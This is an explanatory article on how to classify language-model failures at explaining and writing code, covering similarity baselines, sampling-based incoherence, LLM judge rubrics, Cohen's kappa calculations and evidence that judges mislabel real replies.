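The correlation evidently responds to unrelated text, but it describes a whole collection, so it can't identify which summaries are bad. We also can't infer from GPT-3's 0.056 that about 80% of its summaries were unrelated, because the table is for bills, not programs.

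Shuffling can also provide a baseline for individual explanations. The evaluator takes explanations known to be correct and compares each with the reference descriptions of all the programs. The mismatched pairs are negative controls, meaning deliberately wrong pairs that a working method must reject. Here are some invented scores for three programs:

| Correct explanation of | Reference: keeps odds | Reference: sorts | Reference: counts vowels |
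|---|---|---|---|
| `f`, which keeps odds | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| A sorting function | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| A vowel counter | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

The matched pairs average 0.90 and the six mismatched pairs average 0.38, with a maximum of 0.55. If the evaluator treats any score up to 0.55 as unrelated, it correctly rejects two new replies for `f`, a soup recipe (0.12) and an explanation of quicksort (0.53). But it accepts the misreading "It keeps the even numbers", which scores 0.93, higher than the correct explanation.

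With hundreds of programs, the evaluator can set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the mismatched scores. About 5% of unrelated explanations should then pass, provided that the model's unrelated output resembles the shuffled explanations. Comparing each reply with every reference also helps to identify generic replies. "This function takes an input, processes it and returns a result" may score moderately well for `f`, but about as well for the vowel counter.

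Some methods train the embedding model on the shuffled pairs. Mastropaolo and colleagues introduced one called SIDE in *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023). The model learns to place the vector for a piece of code near that of a suitable summary and far from that of an unsuitable one. It can then compare an explanation with the code, without a reference description. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2026) rebuilt SIDE with 251,820 Java and Python functions and took the unsuitable summaries at random from other functions. This helps the model spot unrelated text but does little to train it on misreadings, because a random summary will hardly ever differ from the right one by a single crucial word.

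### Why "even" and "odd" score alike

"It keeps the even numbers" and "It keeps the odd numbers" share four of their five words and describe the same kind of operation. Embedding models capture that common subject well but often give too little weight to the word that reverses the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that are identical except that one adds "very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

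*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 29 embedding models score a sentence as closer to a known paraphrase than to a near-copy with a different meaning. The near-copy scored at least as close as the paraphrase in 30.96% of cases when it replaced a word with its opposite, 29.17% when it added a negation, and 20.84% when it swapped who did what to whom.

The paraphrase still scored higher about 70% of the time, but the threshold still fails because a misreading can score only a little below a correct explanation and far above unrelated text such as a soup recipe. Lowering the threshold would admit more unrelated text, and raising it enough to exclude the misreading would reject many correct explanations that use different words.

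A model trained to detect contradiction may do better. Li and colleagues used one to filter their near-copies, keeping only those it classified, with more than 90% confidence, as contradicting the original. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. The detector's classifications at that confidence level were therefore nearly always right, but the check did not measure how many contradictions it missed. An evaluator could run such a detector on the explanations that pass the similarity threshold, but would still need a correct reference description.

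### Repeated sampling

When there is no reference solution, an evaluator can ask the model for several programs and see whether they agree. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define incoherence as the probability that two programs, sampled independently for the same task, give different outputs on a random input. In symbols, with programs P₁ and P₂ and input X:

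I = Pr[P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X)]

The error E is the probability that one sampled program gives a different output from the correct solution. If a task has exactly one correct output for each input, at least one of two programs that disagree must be wrong. Each is wrong with probability E, so the chance of disagreement, I, is at most 2E. Any disagreement therefore proves that the model sometimes gets the task wrong. This doesn't hold for tasks that allow several correct outputs, because two correct programs may disagree.

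The next table applies this to the odd-numbers task, assuming every input is a non-empty list. Two programs are drawn at random from ten, and the same program can be drawn twice.

| The ten programs | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| All keep the odds | 0 | 0 |
| Eight keep the odds, two keep the evens | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| All keep the evens | 1 | 0 |
| All are a bare `pass` | 1 | 0 |
| Each solves a different wrong task | 1 | 0.90 |

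The last row assumes that the ten programs never agree. The third row shows a consistent misreading, which goes completely undetected because all ten programs agree, like the uniformly wrong programs that Richter and Papadakis found. Degenerate text can go undetected in the same way.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. Among the tasks on which a model made errors, incoherence was above zero for 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. When all the programs for a task agreed, their average error was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% across all tasks.

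Sampling more programs per task raises the detection rate but costs more. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the rate was 40% with two programs, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty, while the cost rose from under $2 to about $44. Making the model's choice of words more random also raised the rate, from 54% at the lowest setting to 81% at the highest.

Incoherence also can't show which failure occurred, since two misreadings can disagree as easily as two unrelated programs. But the evaluator can use the same runs to reduce the amount of reading, by grouping programs that behave identically on the test inputs and labeling one from each group. In the second row of the table, that means reading two programs instead of ten.

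## How is a language model set up to judge the type of failure?

Many failures, including most misreadings, still have to be read after the rules and tests have run. A language model acting as a judge can read thousands of replies, but it needs instructions on what to look for. No published protocol seems to use exactly the labels "misinterpretation" and "unrelated output", but two from 2026 are close enough to adapt. In one, the judge separates incoherent answers from fluent wrong ones. In the other, it labels how models respond to programming requests that are impossible to fulfil.

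### The parts of a judge

To label the reply "It keeps the even numbers", the judge needs the program `f`, the instruction to explain it, and the reply itself. Without `f`, the judge can't distinguish a misreading from a correct explanation of some other function. A reference answer, such as "`f` returns the odd numbers in `xs`, in their original order", also helps, because judges misread code too. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributes 19% of judges' wrong rejections of correct code to misunderstood code statements.

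*CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine coding, web search and vision, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label more than 700 failed runs by six models. The judge received the task, the expected answer, a summary of the run and a text log of the model's actions, but no screenshots. It therefore had to infer visual errors, such as misreading a small detail in an image, from text. Three of its nine labels describe such errors, and those three made up 29% of all the labels it assigned.

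*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) defines misinterpretation as misinterpreting the legal context or the question. This is circular, so the meaning comes mostly from the list of typical forms that follows. The list includes overlooking an important part of the context, misunderstanding a word or number, and drawing a wrong inference from the model's own earlier text. The last of these counts here as an implementation error.

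Definitions also have to cover code that the model never received. For example, a model might be given `[x for x in xs if ok(x)]` without the definition of `ok`. If it replies "It keeps the odd numbers", it has made an assumption that nothing in the program contradicts. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) treats such assumptions as a separate failure from misunderstanding the instruction and from reasoning badly on reasonable assumptions. It likens bad reasoning on reasonable assumptions to hallucination, which would make "hallucination" roughly a synonym for implementation error.

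The remaining choices are the order in which the judge considers the labels, whether it may pick more than one, what it does when none fits, and what evidence it must give.

### Incoherent, or fluent and wrong?

The first protocol comes from an experiment on attention heads, the components of a model that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) studied retrieval heads, which copy information from the prompt, and retrieval-transition heads, which draw on information in one language while the model writes the corresponding words in another. The tasks were multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, not code.

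For each language, they disabled the 25 strongest heads of one kind in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784 heads in all. An attention head gives every available token a score s, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Patel and colleagues disabled a head by replacing all its scores with −1,000,000,000. They say that this brings the weights close to zero, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so equal scores give equal weights. With three tokens, each would get a weight of 1/3. If the software follows the published formula, a disabled head still contributes an average of all the tokens, though it can no longer give some tokens more weight than others.

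They then collected the questions that the intact model answered correctly and that it got wrong both with the retrieval heads disabled and with the transition heads disabled. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judged the wrong answers. It received the question, the intact model's correct answer and the wrong answer, and had to choose one primary failure:

- **Lack of coherence:** broken grammar, gibberish, repetition or unrelated tangents.
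- **Lack of retrieval:** a fluent answer based on missing, wrong or invented information.
- **Other:** anything else, such as an answer in the wrong language, with a one-line description.

The table shows how often the judge chose lack of coherence on MMLU-ProX, the multiple-choice set.

| Language | Questions | Retrieval heads disabled | Transition heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,454 | 10.3% | 30.7% |
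| Chinese | 1,311 | 6.8% | 23.1% |
| German | 1,738 | 13.2% | 64.3% |
| Afrikaans | 1,707 | 26.6% | 82.9% |
| Swahili | 890 | 84.2% | 92.6% |

The model got every one of these questions wrong whether its retrieval heads or its transition heads were disabled, so a pass rate would not distinguish the two conditions. The labels differ greatly in German, where disabling the retrieval heads mostly left fluent wrong answers and disabling the transition heads mostly produced incoherent ones. This suggests that the transition heads help the model write coherently in the target language. In Swahili, most answers were incoherent in both conditions, and only 22.6% of the intact model's answers were correct.

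One author labelled 50 of the answers without seeing the judge's labels. The author and the judge agreed on 39, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.633. Among the 40 answers that neither labelled "other", they agreed on 37, for a kappa of 0.851. Each used "other" six times, but they agreed on only two of those answers, so that label was unreliable. The sample seems to come only from the Chinese and English answers, which would leave the labels unchecked in German and Afrikaans, where they matter most.

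An evaluator can't apply these labels to code without changing them. Lack of coherence covers degenerate text and some replies that drift off topic. But a fluent explanation of quicksort in reply to `f` and the answer "It keeps the even numbers" would probably both count as lack of retrieval. The judge would also have to decide whether a fluent answer is about the given program at all.

### Requests that nobody can fulfil

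The second protocol does concern code. Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that no program can satisfy and 91 similar ones that a program can. One impossible request is for code that uses `serde_ultra`, a Rust package that nobody has ever published. Each request has a one-sentence memo that gives the correct answer. The memo for the `serde_ultra` request says that the package doesn't exist. Seventeen open-weight models produced 6,137 responses.

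Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses. It received the request, the response and the memo, and first labelled the response a hallucination, a refusal or correct. "Correct" covers sound answers that don't refuse, such as code that fixes a misspelt package name and uses the real package. On the impossible requests, 54% of responses were hallucinations, 31% were refusals and 15% were correct. The judge then assigned each hallucination one of four behaviours.

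| Behaviour | Share of hallucinations | What the model does | Closest label here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident fabrication | 66% | Writes the code with no warning | None |
| Hedged compliance | 19% | Warns of a problem, then writes the code anyway | None |
| Task substitution | 13% | Solves another task, drops a requirement or repeats a memorised solution | Misinterpretation or unrelated output |
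| Degenerate output | Under 2% | Returns placeholders, repetition or nothing | Degenerate text or no answer |

The first two behaviours have no counterpart because the error is in the request. A model that writes code for `serde_ultra` may have correctly identified what the user wanted.

Task substitution is the most relevant behaviour, but the label would cover both of the failures that this kind of evaluation needs to separate. One request is for the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, but only among runs of even length. A model that returns the textbook solution has misinterpreted the request, because its code ignores "even length" but still addresses the problem. A model that returns a sorting function has produced unrelated output. Checking whether the code runs wouldn't help much, since 88% of the task substitutions used only real code that could run, and the error was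 in how a name, comment or explanation described the code.

The rubric also contains six decision rules for awkward cases. One rule labels a response as a hallucination, not a refusal, if it calls the task impossible and then writes the code anyway. Without that rule, a judge could reasonably choose either label, and its choice might vary between responses.

### Why a rule handled the empty replies

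Some reasoning models never reached an answer on some requests. MiniMax-M3 used all 16,384 of its allowed tokens on reasoning for 28 of the 361 requests. When the judge received an empty answer and a memo saying the task was impossible, it often returned "refusal". The empty answer contained no evidence for that label, so the judge apparently took it from the memo. Refusing an impossible request is correct, so the label would have credited the model with a refusal it never wrote.

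Dasu and colleagues therefore added a rule that runs before the judge. If a response hit the token limit and contains no answer, software labels it as degenerate output. The rule accounts for 33 of the 46 responses in that category.

A judge should label what the user received, not what the model might have written with a higher token limit. The judge's guesses did have some basis. When the researchers reran nine requests that had drawn empty replies from a related model, MiniMax-M2.7, six produced refusals. MiniMax-M3 finished 23 of its 28 unanswered requests when given a limit of 131,072 tokens.

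Calling these replies hallucinations also inflates the hallucination rate. It added about five points for MiniMax-M3, whose rate of 23% was still the lowest of the 17. A separate "no answer" label avoids both problems, and ordinary code tasks need one too. Without it, a judge that receives an empty reply and the reference "`f` returns the odd numbers" might decide that the reply misses the point of `f` and call it a misinterpretation.

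### Working out Cohen's kappa

To check the judge, one author labelled a gold set of 138 responses. This table compares the two sets of labels.

| | Judge: hallucination | Judge: refusal | Judge: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: hallucination | 42 | 3 | 0 | 45 |
| Human: refusal | 0 | 41 | 0 | 41 |
| Human: correct | 5 | 0 | 47 | 52 |
| Total | 47 | 44 | 47 | 138 |

The diagonal cells are the agreements: 42 + 41 + 47 = 130. The observed agreement is therefore 130 / 138 = 0.942.

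Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The human labeled 45 of the 138 responses as hallucinations, and the judge labeled 47. If the two had assigned their labels independently, the probability of both choosing "hallucination" for the same response would be (45/138) × (47/138) = 0.111. The same calculation gives 0.095 for refusals and 0.128 for correct answers, so the three add up to an expected agreement of 0.334.

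Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.942 − 0.334) / (1 − 0.334) = 0.608 / 0.666 = 0.91

The author first labelled the responses without seeing the judge's labels, then reviewed and settled every disagreement. The table uses the settled labels, so the agreement between the author and the judge, which is high, was probably lower originally.

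Agreement was much lower on the behaviour labels. The human and the judge chose the same behaviour for only 67% of the 42 responses that both called hallucinations. Confident fabrication makes up about two thirds of all hallucinations, so if the 42 had the same mix, a judge that always chose it would have agreed with the human about as often. Dasu and colleagues treat their behaviour results as indicative only. The 13% for task substitution and any estimate of unrelated output based on it are therefore rough.

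### Quotations as evidence

Requiring evidence for each label can make labels more reliable. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents add different features to the same codebase while exchanging messages, and used a judge to find faults in the messages. They concluded that judges have trouble applying abstract labels like "hallucination" reliably, so they used narrower ones, such as a false claim that nobody corrected. The judge had to quote at least two exact passages, could choose at most one label per conversation, and had to give no label if the evidence was weak. A judge with these rules will miss some real faults, so its counts are probably too low.

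The judge can show misinterpretation by quoting both the reply and the program. If the reply says "It keeps the even numbers", the judge can quote "even numbers" alongside the program's `if x % 2`, which keeps odd numbers, so readers can see the conflict. Software can also confirm that both quoted passages exist. Unrelated output is harder to prove because the program contains no matching passage to quote. Khatua and colleagues handled a similar problem with unanswered questions by requiring the judge to quote the question and then show that the reply was missing or irrelevant. For unrelated output, the judge can quote the reply's main claim and state that nothing in the program corresponds to it.

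A second judge in the same study, GPT-5, labelled why whole runs had failed. If the messages contained no explicit evidence of a coordination failure, it had to attribute the failure to an agent's own coding. Human experts agreed with it on 48 of 50 runs. A default like this gives consistent labels, but it puts every unclear case in the same category. On code tasks with short replies, a default of "implementation error" could be applied to most of the failures, so "wrong, cause unknown" is a safer choice.

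### One label, several, or none of them

*CocoaBench*, by contrast, had its judge return only label codes, with no reasoning, which makes the output easy to process but hard to check. The judge could assign several labels to a run and had to include any that fitted even partly. The published percentages are shares of all labels, not of runs, and the two can differ. Suppose 100 runs fail. In 60 the model only misreads the program, in 20 it only produces unrelated output, and in 20 it does both. The judge assigns 120 labels, 80 of them for misinterpretation, so misinterpretation makes up 67% of the labels but occurs in 80% of the failed runs.

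The judge used its "other" option in fewer than 0.5% of runs. This doesn't prove that the nine labels cover everything, because the prompt allowed "other" only when no other label fitted. Some labels are also very broad. "Incorrect reasoning" covers both a model that solves a simpler problem than the one it was given and a model that understands the problem but chooses a bad strategy. A judge could therefore apply that label perfectly and still not separate misinterpretation from implementation error.

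An evaluator who doesn't yet know which labels are needed can start without any. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) asked judges to describe in their own words the most important fault in each of 297 failed outputs from tasks such as translation and question answering. The judge then went through the descriptions one at a time, adding each to an existing group or starting a new one. The strongest judges, including GPT-4o, identified the same fault as a human annotator about two thirds of the time, compared with 31% for a very small model. Even the higher rate is too low for counting failures, but running this method on a few dozen failures would be an easy way to find out which labels a rubric lacks.

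Scores are an older alternative to labels. *Source Code Foundation Models are Transferable Binary Analysis Knowledge Bases* (2024) used GPT-4 to score summaries of decompiled code separately for functionality and context relevance. Decompiled code is source code that software reconstructs from a compiled program. In principle, a misreading should score well on relevance and badly on functionality, while unrelated output should score badly on both. But a summary with no specific context got a neutral 3 for relevance, and a correct but low-level description got a neutral 3 for functionality. A vague reply with no information about the program could therefore score higher than a misreading.

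Failures in code generation can be easier to judge if the model writes out its plan first. In *Idea First, Code Later*, a judge labelled each plan before the model turned it into code. When the judge rated a plan correct, the program usually passed, and the remaining failures arose in the coding. Programs exceeded the time limit far more often when the judge had expected the plan to be too slow. The test results gave some independent support for the judge's labels.

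The software that reads the judge's labels can also misread them. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a first run in which the judge apparently labelled 190 answers CORRECT, 10 RETRACTED and none INCORRECT. That implied that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters had initially answered every trivia question correctly. The software had evidently found the word CORRECT inside INCORRECT, since the fix was to match whole words and look for INCORRECT first. The labels "related" and "unrelated" would cause the same error. The researchers had saved the model's answers, so they only had to repeat the grading.

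### A rubric for the two failures

Here is a short rubric for explanations of code that puts these choices together. Software first labels as "no answer" any reply that is empty or hit the length limit before answering. For the rest, the judge receives the program, the instruction, the reply and a reference description, and follows these steps:

1. If the reply refuses to answer, choose **no answer**.
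2. Read from the top and find the first fault, meaning a passage that is false or has nothing specific to do with this program. If there is none, choose **correct**.
3. If nothing in the program corresponds to the passage, or it would fit almost any program, choose **unrelated output**. Quote the passage.
4. If the reply had already described the relevant part of the program correctly and then went wrong, choose **implementation error**. Quote the correct description and the mistake.
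5. If the passage contradicts the program or the instruction, choose **misinterpretation**. Quote the passage and the words or code it contradicts.
6. If the reply is wrong but too short to show why, choose **cause unknown**. If no label fits, choose **other** and describe the fault in one line.

The judge should give its quotations before its label. Lehtinen and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to answer first and then invent reasons for wrong answers, and a judge that starts with the label could do the same.

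The rubric gives these results for `f`, which keeps the odd numbers. In the last row, the model had to predict the value of `f([2, 3, 4])`, which is `[3]`.

| Reply | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (Empty) | None needed | No answer |
| "It removes every odd number." | "removes every odd number" conflicts with `if x % 2` | Misinterpretation |
| "It keeps the odd numbers, so f([2, 3, 4]) is [3, 4]." | "keeps the odd numbers" conflicts with "[3, 4]" | Implementation error |
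| "It picks a pivot and splits the list around it." | Nothing in `f` corresponds to "pivot" | Unrelated output |
| "It processes the input and returns a result." | The sentence fits almost any function | Unrelated output |
| "It keeps the odd numbers. Now soak the lentils." | Nothing in `f` corresponds to "soak the lentils" | Unrelated output |
| `[3, 4]` | The reply shows no working | Cause unknown |

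Before using the judge on real replies, the evaluator should test it on cases like these, where the right label is known. The tests should include some negative controls, such as `f` paired with a correct explanation of a vowel counter, which the judge must label as unrelated output. Another useful test is a true statement that the reference omits, such as "It keeps negative odd numbers too", because a judge that relies too heavily on the reference may reject it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) used six constructed cases of this kind, including a correct answer with extra true details, to test seven judges on a rubric for factual answers. All seven passed, but they differed in how well they judged realistic answers.

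## How far can the judge's labels be trusted?

A judge can pass a handful of constructed tests and still mislabel real replies. To check it properly, an evaluator needs replies whose correct labels don't depend on anyone reading the code. Wang, Wang and He (2026) got such labels in *MintEval* by running the code. The judge they tested rejected every program taken from a different task but accepted every incorrect attempt at the right task.

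### Comparing two programs bar by bar

MintEval tests whether a model can turn a trader's instructions into a program that follows them. Software first builds a reference program from a library of 20 building blocks, such as rules for when to buy, how much to buy and when to sell. A language model rewrites that program as an informal message that one trader might send another. The model under test then writes its own program from the message.

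Both programs then trade on the same two years of Bitcoin prices, with the same fees. The prices are divided into 15-minute intervals called bars. At the end of each bar, each program returns a target position, where 1 is a full bet that the price will rise, −1 a full bet that it will fall, and 0 no bet.

The main score, ActionMatch, is the share of active bars on which the two targets are equal. A bar is active if either program holds or targets a position. Suppose both programs stay out of the market for 80 of 100 bars, and their targets match on 15 of the other 20. ActionMatch is then 15/20, or 0.75. If inactive bars counted too, the score would be a misleadingly high 0.95.

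Wang and colleagues call a program a silent failure if it runs but scores below 0.9, a cutoff they acknowledge is a convention. On the full set of 800 tasks, 72.9% of GPT-5.4-mini's attempts were silent failures, but the figure would be 65.5% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 84.0% with one of 0.99.

Some of these faults are small and easy to miss. Suppose the instruction in the message is to sell if the price falls 2% below the purchase price. A program that bought at 100 should then sell once the price drops below 98. One kind of faulty program recalculates this limit from the latest price at every bar. When the price slips to 99, the limit moves to 97.02, and at 98.5 it moves to 96.53. If the price then reaches 97.5, the faulty program doesn't sell, although it should.

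Another faulty program is supposed to buy when the price rises above its recent peak, but it includes the current bar in that peak. No price can exceed a maximum that includes it, so the program never buys. In both cases the code contains everything the message mentions, and someone skimming it would probably approve.

### What the judge accepted

Wang and colleagues took the judge's prompt from QuantCode-Bench, an earlier benchmark of trading code, and used its default model, Claude Sonnet 4. The judge received the message and the generated program, but no reference program or record of the trades. It assessed two models' programs for a subset of 200 tasks.

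| Model that wrote the program | Programs judged | Silent failures | Silent failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 200 | 55 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 163 | 120 | 120 |

The judge also accepted the 188 programs that scored at least 0.9. Because it accepted all 363 programs, its verdicts cannot be used to identify the 175 faulty ones.

A judge that approves everything would produce the same table, so Wang and colleagues added a negative control. They paired messages with programs written for other tasks that used a different family of trading signals. The judge rejected all seven pairs.

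Seven mismatched programs is a very small sample. If a judge catches a share p of mismatched programs, the chance that it catches seven in a row is p⁷. Setting p⁷ equal to 0.025 gives p = 0.59, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. So a judge that misses four in ten mismatched programs could still get a perfect score on this control about one time in 40. The mismatches were also easy to catch because the programs used a different family of signals. A program with the right signal but selling rules from a different program would be a harder test.

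By the same calculation, the judge does much worse on silent failures. It caught none in 175 attempts, which would be surprising if it could catch more than about 2% of them, assuming the cases are independent. They aren't entirely independent, because both models worked on the same tasks, but this hardly affects the conclusion.

The result applies to one prompt and one model from 2025, and a newer judge might notice a limit that moves when it shouldn't. The prompt also asked for a pass or a fail, not a type of failure. Still, the result suggests that a judge can recognise a program for a different task, at least when the difference is large, but is nearly useless for finding programs that are on topic and wrong. If such a judge also decides which replies count as failures, most on-topic failures will never be labelled, and unrelated output will make up far too large a share of the labelled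 failures.

### Wrong without a misreading

MintEval also shows that it is unsafe to treat every wrong program as a misreading. In a second version of the test, the model under test received a list of the building blocks and had to identify which ones the message described, along with their settings. Three of the four models tested this way got about 94% of these details right.

Even when the models had read the message entirely correctly, they still wrote faulty programs. Of the 1,767 programs that ran in these cases, 79.2% were silent failures. The share was 66.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, 79.1% for Claude Haiku and 93.4% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Most of these roughly 1,400 failures therefore look like implementation errors.

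The true share of implementation errors may be somewhat lower. Choosing from a menu is easier than working out a strategy, and a model can select "sell 2% below the purchase price" without understanding how that rule works from bar to bar. A few of the messages may also be ambiguous. The models tested with the menu were also small or cheap. Opus 5.5, which was tested only without the menu, reproduced 57.5% of its 200 strategies exactly.

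An evaluator who has a reference program could give the judge more information, such as the first bar on which the two programs disagree and the values each was using. For the selling rule above, the judge would see a limit of 98 in one program and 96.53 in the other. Judging that difference seems far easier than judging whether the code as a whole matches the message, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

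### Judges that misread the code

A judge has to read the program before it can say whether someone else has misread it, and it can make the same mistakes. The 2025 study *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* measured this with eight models that are now well out of date. They judged 1,405 Java functions and 1,281 Python functions, and the researchers compared the verdicts with test results. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall:

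| Language | Correct functions accepted | Wrong functions accepted | Cohen's kappa with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72% | 50% | 0.21 |
| Python | 46% | 35% | 0.10 |

The researchers read a sample of the eight judges' explanations to find out why the judges made mistakes. When judges accepted wrong code, the most common reason (37%) was that they missed the faulty behaviour. In another 32% of cases, the judge lacked information about code elsewhere in the project that the function needed, and in 27% the requirements were ambiguous. When judges rejected correct code, the most common reason (33%) was an invented fault. The explanations described faults in statements that weren't in the function, or listed a requirement as missing when the code met it.

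The researchers then planted small bugs in 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 had both correctly accepted. Each model rejected at least 88% of the altered functions. GPT-4-turbo did far worse on incorrect Java functions that models had written, accepting half of them. Planted bugs may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a judge's score on constructed cases probably overstates its accuracy.

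The high score also came partly from a tendency to reject code. GPT-4-turbo had accepted all of the original functions, but when the researchers rewrote them without changing what the code did, for instance by turning one kind of loop into another, it rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones.

The wording of the prompt can make a judge much more likely to reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models correct solutions and asked whether they met the requirements. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the solutions when asked only for a yes or no. It accepted 22.0% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and 11.0% when it asked for both an explanation and a fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell less, from 78.0% to 67.0%. Jin and Chen think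 that asking for a fix biases the model toward judging the code faulty.

A second prompt asked the model to describe what the program should do, then what the code does, and only then to compare the two. With that prompt, GPT-4o's acceptance rate for the HumanEval solutions rose to 85.4%. Claude stayed at 78.0%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse on MBPP than with the plain question. All of the solutions in this experiment were correct, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 100%, and GPT-4o's higher score may mean that the new prompt made it more accurate or only more lenient.

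A rubric that tells the judge to find the first fault in a reply can also lead it to find faults in correct replies. The evaluator should therefore include plenty of correct replies in the test cases and measure how often the judge labels one a misreading.

### Broken code and a steady score

A judge's individual mistakes don't necessarily cancel out in the overall score. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) describes a case in which the overall score barely changed when the model's output did.

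The model was a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained further with a judge's approval as its reward. In the original evaluation, it wrote 32 answers to each of 421 Python problems. Fetanat later reran the released model on different hardware and had the larger Qwen-2.5-72B judge the answers. The score was Pass@32, the estimated chance that the judge approves at least one of 32 attempts at a problem.

| | First run | Second run |
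|---|---|---|
| Answers that are not valid Python | 0.42% | 66.90% |
| Judge's Pass@32 | 96.67% | 93.95% |

Two thirds of the answers in the second run could not execute, but the score fell by less than three points. Nearly all of the invalid answers (98.6%) had an unmatched closing bracket, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. The judge approved 60.56% of the invalid answers, compared with 83.35% of the valid ones.

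Pass@32 then hid most of the remaining difference, because a single approval is enough for a problem to count as solved. Even if the judge approved only 10% of the attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one approval in 32 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. The judge's scores for the model before and after the extra training were 16 points apart with one attempt per problem, but less than one point apart with 128.

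Fetanat couldn't establish what had gone wrong with the model. The judge also scored the two sets of answers in separate runs, so a change in its behaviour may explain some of the small drop. But the judge's score also changed little in a controlled check, where adding a surplus bracket to between 10% and 60% of the original model's answers moved its Pass@32 by at most 0.24 points.

How much a missed syntax error matters depends on what the labels are used for. A judge that overlooks a stray bracket, as many people would, can still be right that the code addresses the task. The bracket matters little when separating misreadings from unrelated output, where the answer would count as an implementation error if its logic is sound. But it stops the code from running, so a judge that misses it is unreliable on whether the code works. Python's own parser catches such errors with very little computation,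 and Fetanat recommends publishing the share of answers that parse beside every score from a judge. On the second run's answers, requiring both the judge's approval and valid syntax cut the model's score with 128 attempts from 96.44% to 66.51%.

### Following the rubric too closely

A judge can also read everything correctly, follow its instructions and still give the wrong result. A researcher checking a judge's decisions by hand found a reply about a different subject from the question's. The judge described the reply as failing to address the question but passed it anyway. Its guidelines were to look for false claims about the question's subject, and the reply made no claims about it.

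Under guidelines like these, the lentil soup recipe would pass as an explanation of `f`. Checking relevance before truth fixes this problem, but there will be others. For example, a rule might tell the judge to label a reply a misinterpretation only if it can quote the code that the reply contradicts. If the reply wrongly says that `f` also sorts its result, there is no line about sorting to quote, and a judge that applies the rule literally might label the claim unrelated output.

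Errors of this kind don't cancel out the way random errors tend to. The judge passes every soup recipe, so its count of failures is always too low. Running the judge again won't correct the count, and neither will adding a second judge that follows the same guidelines just as closely.

### What agreement shows

Despite these failures, judges can agree well with each other. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. For each of 1,492 pairs of a question and a model that had failed it, Claude Fable 5.2 read one wrong answer and labelled the cause. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, repeated the work. The two gave the same cause for 84% of the pairs (Cohen's kappa 0.81).

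That agreement is high for a choice among several causes. It shows that the labels don't depend much on which of these two models assigns them, but not that the labels are right. Kelly and colleagues spot-checked the labels but didn't validate them against human annotators, and they call the shares approximate. Both judges were also among the models being tested. Most of the errors were visual, such as miscounting objects, and none of the questions asked a model to explain a program.

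Two judges can agree because they make the same mistake. Two copies of the trading judge would agree on all 363 programs and be wrong about 175 of them. Judges from different companies may also share biases, since they are trained on much of the same text. If both tend to label vague replies as misinterpretations, they will often agree on those replies, and this will raise kappa, which corrects only for chance agreement.

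The two judges agreed less on finer details. The first labeled 40% of the failures as near misses, meaning answers that were off by one or had a single wrong element, while the second labeled 32% that way. The first judge found hedging in 19% and the second in 13%.

A rubric can bias human annotators and model judges in the same way. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) classified 5,245 errors that models made on questions presented as text or images. The judge's prompt described one category, misreading the question, as "Rarely used" and added that two other categories cover about 90% of errors. On a sample of 50 errors, human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2 at a kappa of 0.57 and with Claude at 0.69, while the two models agreed with each other at 0.64. This agreement is respectable, but the humans followed the same guidelines as the models. If both label few errors as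 misreadings, we can't tell whether misreadings are rare or the guidelines discouraged that label. A rubric meant to measure how common misreading is should not include an expected rate.

Dasu and colleagues compared the judge with another judge on 138 responses to programming requests, but comparing it with a person gives better evidence. The most encouraging such comparison for unrelated output comes from ordinary conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge which of two replies stayed more on topic, with ties allowed. One of the researchers scored 80 of these comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 on 75 (93.75%). With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

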